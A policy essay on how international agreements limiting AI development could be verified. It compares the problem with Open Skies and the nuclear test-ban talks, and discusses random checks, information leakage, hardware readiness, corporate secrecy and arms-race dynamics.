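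Random checks work well even for a large data centre, because the number needed does not depend on its size. If 1 per cent of the recorded stretches are false, the chance that 300 random checks miss all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Catching a host that falsified only 0.1 per cent with the same probability would take about 3,000 checks, which computers could make far more easily than teams of visitors could.

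Rerunning the same calculation can give slightly different results, for example because the chips added the numbers in a different order. Even a tiny difference would produce a completely different hash, so the facility has to compare the weights themselves and allow a small margin. A cheating host might be able to exploit that margin by constructing snapshots that look right without having done the training, and catching this would require further tests. The inspecting state would also need power meters or other sensors to find work that the host had left out of its records.

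The limit on what information leaves the facility is AI's closest equivalent to the treaty's 30-centimetre limit on image resolution. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of 8 bits each, and the facility reports 10,000 results a day, each a pass or a fail. Each result carries at most one bit, so sending out all the weights this way would take about 2.2 million years, even if the inspecting state had secretly programmed the facility to do it.

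A description of a training method is much shorter than a model's weights. A page of 3,000 characters is about 24,000 bits, which the same facility could send in three days. An honest host would probably notice, because it expects every check to pass and the message would appear as a strange series of failed checks. But the example suggests that this kind of limit protects weights much better than it protects ideas.

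*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses "filterability" to mean that an inspection system can separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state can check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, considers it a conjecture that any system could achieve this against a determined state. Even a series of innocent-looking summaries might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. A rival could also store the summaries and learn more from them later with better AI.

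### How ready the methods are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* examined six largely independent ways of checking large-scale AI work. The table groups the last three, which all rely on people.

| Method | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Some exist, but researchers with small budgets have broken such features before; secure versions might mean replacing millions of chips |
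| Devices that record data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors, with recomputation | Technical problems remain unsolved; someone would have to build sealed facilities and perhaps millions of sensors |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies | Usable at short notice, but their reliability is unclear |

The researchers could outline a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expected that a determined state could get around the technical methods until much more work was done. Harack and colleagues thought five years of serious effort could make rules about data-centre computation verifiable, but that rules for AI weapons would still be hard to verify. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure device for existing chips in less than two years. They called computing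 sites that both sides trust "a tall order".

These timetables are informed guesses about equipment that nobody had tested against a hostile government. They also assume a serious effort, which had hardly begun. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one promising type of device. Epoch puts the capital cost of a data centre at about $38 billion for each gigawatt its computers use. Spending a small share of that on verification might make the methods ready much sooner, but funding alone would not persuade two governments to trust the result.

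For now, employees may be a more useful source of information than monitoring equipment. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, so a company would find it hard to falsify the records of a major training run without many employees knowing. A whistleblower can reveal a violation without handing over the model. This protection will weaken if AI systems take over more of the engineering, because fewer people will know what a company is doing.

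### Visits once a year, models that change every month

The computing capacity of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the record for power has doubled every ten months. The table compares the seven-month doubling time with some of the treaty's intervals.

| Treaty interval | Length | Growth of the largest site |
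|---|---|---|
| Notice before arrival | 72 hours | 1% |
| Notice before certifying a new aircraft | 60 days | 22% |
| Notice of withdrawal | 6 months | 81% |
| From the deadline for requesting flights to the end of the next year | 15 months | 340% |

Three days' notice is short compared with the pace of AI growth, but the yearly allocation of visits is more worrying. If governments agreed in October on the next year's visits, their list of sites could be badly out of date before the last visit.

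Hardware is easier to track than software. Epoch finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in just under two years, so a rival has many months to notice one and ask to visit it. Software can improve without any construction. Daley points out that better algorithms get more out of the same compute, and that a finished model can gain new abilities if it computes for longer before answering. Inspectors who visited a site twice, a year apart, might count the same 50,000 chips and report no change, although the models running on them had become far more capable.

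This progress also makes rules based on compute harder to enforce. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. They concluded that as dangerous capabilities came to need less compute, undeclared sites would become steadily harder to find, but monitoring declared sites could still work because inspectors would be monitoring every chip there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* doubts that any regime could hold back a given capability for ever, and suggests using the delay to prepare defences.

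The best reply is to monitor continuously and use visits to check the monitors. Daley argues that a regime that detects a forbidden training run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He wants records of training as it happens, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and consequences agreed in advance.

Continuous monitoring of this kind depends on technology that is still years away. If the capacity of the largest data centre kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about 380-fold over the five years that Harack and colleagues allow for developing that technology. That pace will probably not last, but a monitoring system designed for today's sites could well be obsolete by the time it is ready.

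Governments could shorten the delay by testing methods together before they negotiate. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI needs the same kind of cooperation in much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.

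### Companies' secrets

Eisenhower could offer blueprints of American bases because they belonged to the government he led, but an American president could not offer OpenAI's privately owned training code in the same way. The US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches covers business premises as well as homes, so the government would probably need a company's consent or new legislation before it could bring in foreign inspectors. If the Chinese government wanted such visits, it might find it easier to compel its own companies to accept them.

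A single building can also involve several companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch notes that the arrangement at a given site is often secret. The company that lets visitors in may therefore not know what its tenant is doing, and may have no right to reveal it.

The same division makes it hard to assign blame. If inspectors found a forbidden run, they would have to work out whether the cloud company or its customer was responsible, and whether a government had approved it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations they could be expected to detect. A company or government that failed to report such a violation would then look complicit.

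Companies would also judge the risk differently from governments. A government worries mainly about its foreign rival, but a company that reveals its methods could lose business to a domestic competitor. If every treaty party received the findings, the company might worry about leaks to domestic competitors as much as about China.

Chipmakers could gain from inspection. If American officials could verify how foreign customers used the chips they bought, the government might be able to replace broad export bans with narrower rules and let chipmakers sell more. But AI developers would bear much of the risk of exposure, so a government that wanted both groups to cooperate would have to compensate the developers.

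Private companies have been inspected before. Hercules, a private company, hosted Soviet inspectors at its Utah factory under the 1987 missile treaty, and international inspectors regularly visit private chemical plants. Daley's proposal would use national law to make laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would receive only the information that the two governments had agreed on. Each company would then owe its records to its own government, which is easier to accept than an open-ended demand from a rival power.

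Hercules, however, was making missiles for the government, which was in a strong position to insist. AI companies have mostly private customers. Governments would probably obtain chip counts from these companies much sooner than anything about how they train their models.

Governments cannot leave the companies out. Shaw, Herzog and Potter argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design rules. A company's decision to release a model may matter more to a rival state than anything the company's government has planned.

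### When seeing more makes things worse

Even if two governments overcame these problems, they might dislike what they observed. Daley draws his warnings about this from the talks on a complete nuclear test ban. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than scientific findings. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

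Daley's first warning is that evidence of compliance tends to reveal secrets too, the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. His second is that better instruments do not necessarily help, because software that can detect a forbidden training run can also reveal more about everything else at the site. His third is that politicians, not engineers, decide when verification is good enough. Opponents of the test ban emphasised that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which was physically possible but difficult without leaving other signs. Similarly, opponents of an AI agreement could always think of another way to hide a training run.

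These problems can reinforce each other. A host that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about what it is doing. Opponents of the agreement in the other country then use that doubt to demand closer inspection, and this makes the host more afraid of spying. A more powerful monitor can therefore make agreement harder to reach. Daley does not expect to stop this cycle, but proposes to slow it by measuring in advance what each method would leak and having experts from both sides test claims about evasion.

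A regime modelled on Open Skies would avoid some of this pressure, because its visitors would not have to prove that nobody had broken a limit. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that treating AI as a type of weapon to count and cap is a category error. In its view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over the compute, chip factories, talent and energy that go into it. Part of this objection would not apply to a regime modelled on Open Skies, because Open Skies set no caps and inspectors can count chips and measure power without treating them as weapons.

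If the competition is industrial, observation without limits on AI development could mainly show who is winning. Epoch estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Visits that confirmed a large gap might persuade China to spend more on catching up. If they showed that China was closer than the United States believed, the United States might speed up. Neither government would have broken a rule, so neither would have grounds to ask the other to slow down.

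Observation could reassure governments, which often race because they overestimate a rival, as Washington did with the Soviet bomber fleet. Suppose Washington wants to stay at least six months ahead of China and believes its lead is only three months. If visits show that the lead is nine months, American companies can spend more time on safety. If Washington instead believed its lead was nine months and visits showed three, it would have a reason to hurry. Secrecy probably makes underestimating the lead the more common error, since officials who cannot see a rival's work tend to plan for the worst. That favours observation, although it does little to reassure the side that is behind.

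Whether the side that is ahead would agree to be observed depends on what it thinks its lead is worth. Daley expects mutual warning to appeal to both sides if they plan to continue developing AI, do not expect a small lead to become permanent, and consider a sudden emergency effort to catch up worse than openness. If a large lead would bring lasting dominance, the side that is behind should welcome observation and the side that is ahead should refuse it. Trump's remark in Shenzhen that whoever wins "SI" wins suggests he leans towards the view that a large lead would bring lasting dominance.

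The parties could reduce the danger by limiting what visitors report. A government that fears a sudden breakthrough most needs to know whether a site differs from its declaration or has begun an unusually large training run. It does not need a rival's test scores or training methods, which would reveal much more about who is ahead. Satellites already give a rough idea of each side's hardware, so confirming that a site matches its declaration would do little to intensify the race.

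Even a report with few details could tempt the observing government into sabotage if it revealed runaway progress. Daley wants the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. A regime that set no limits on AI development would need a similar agreement for findings that break no rule, such as a right to demand an urgent meeting and a second visit within 48 hours. That would give a frightened government another option to try before sabotage, provided the other side let the visitors in.
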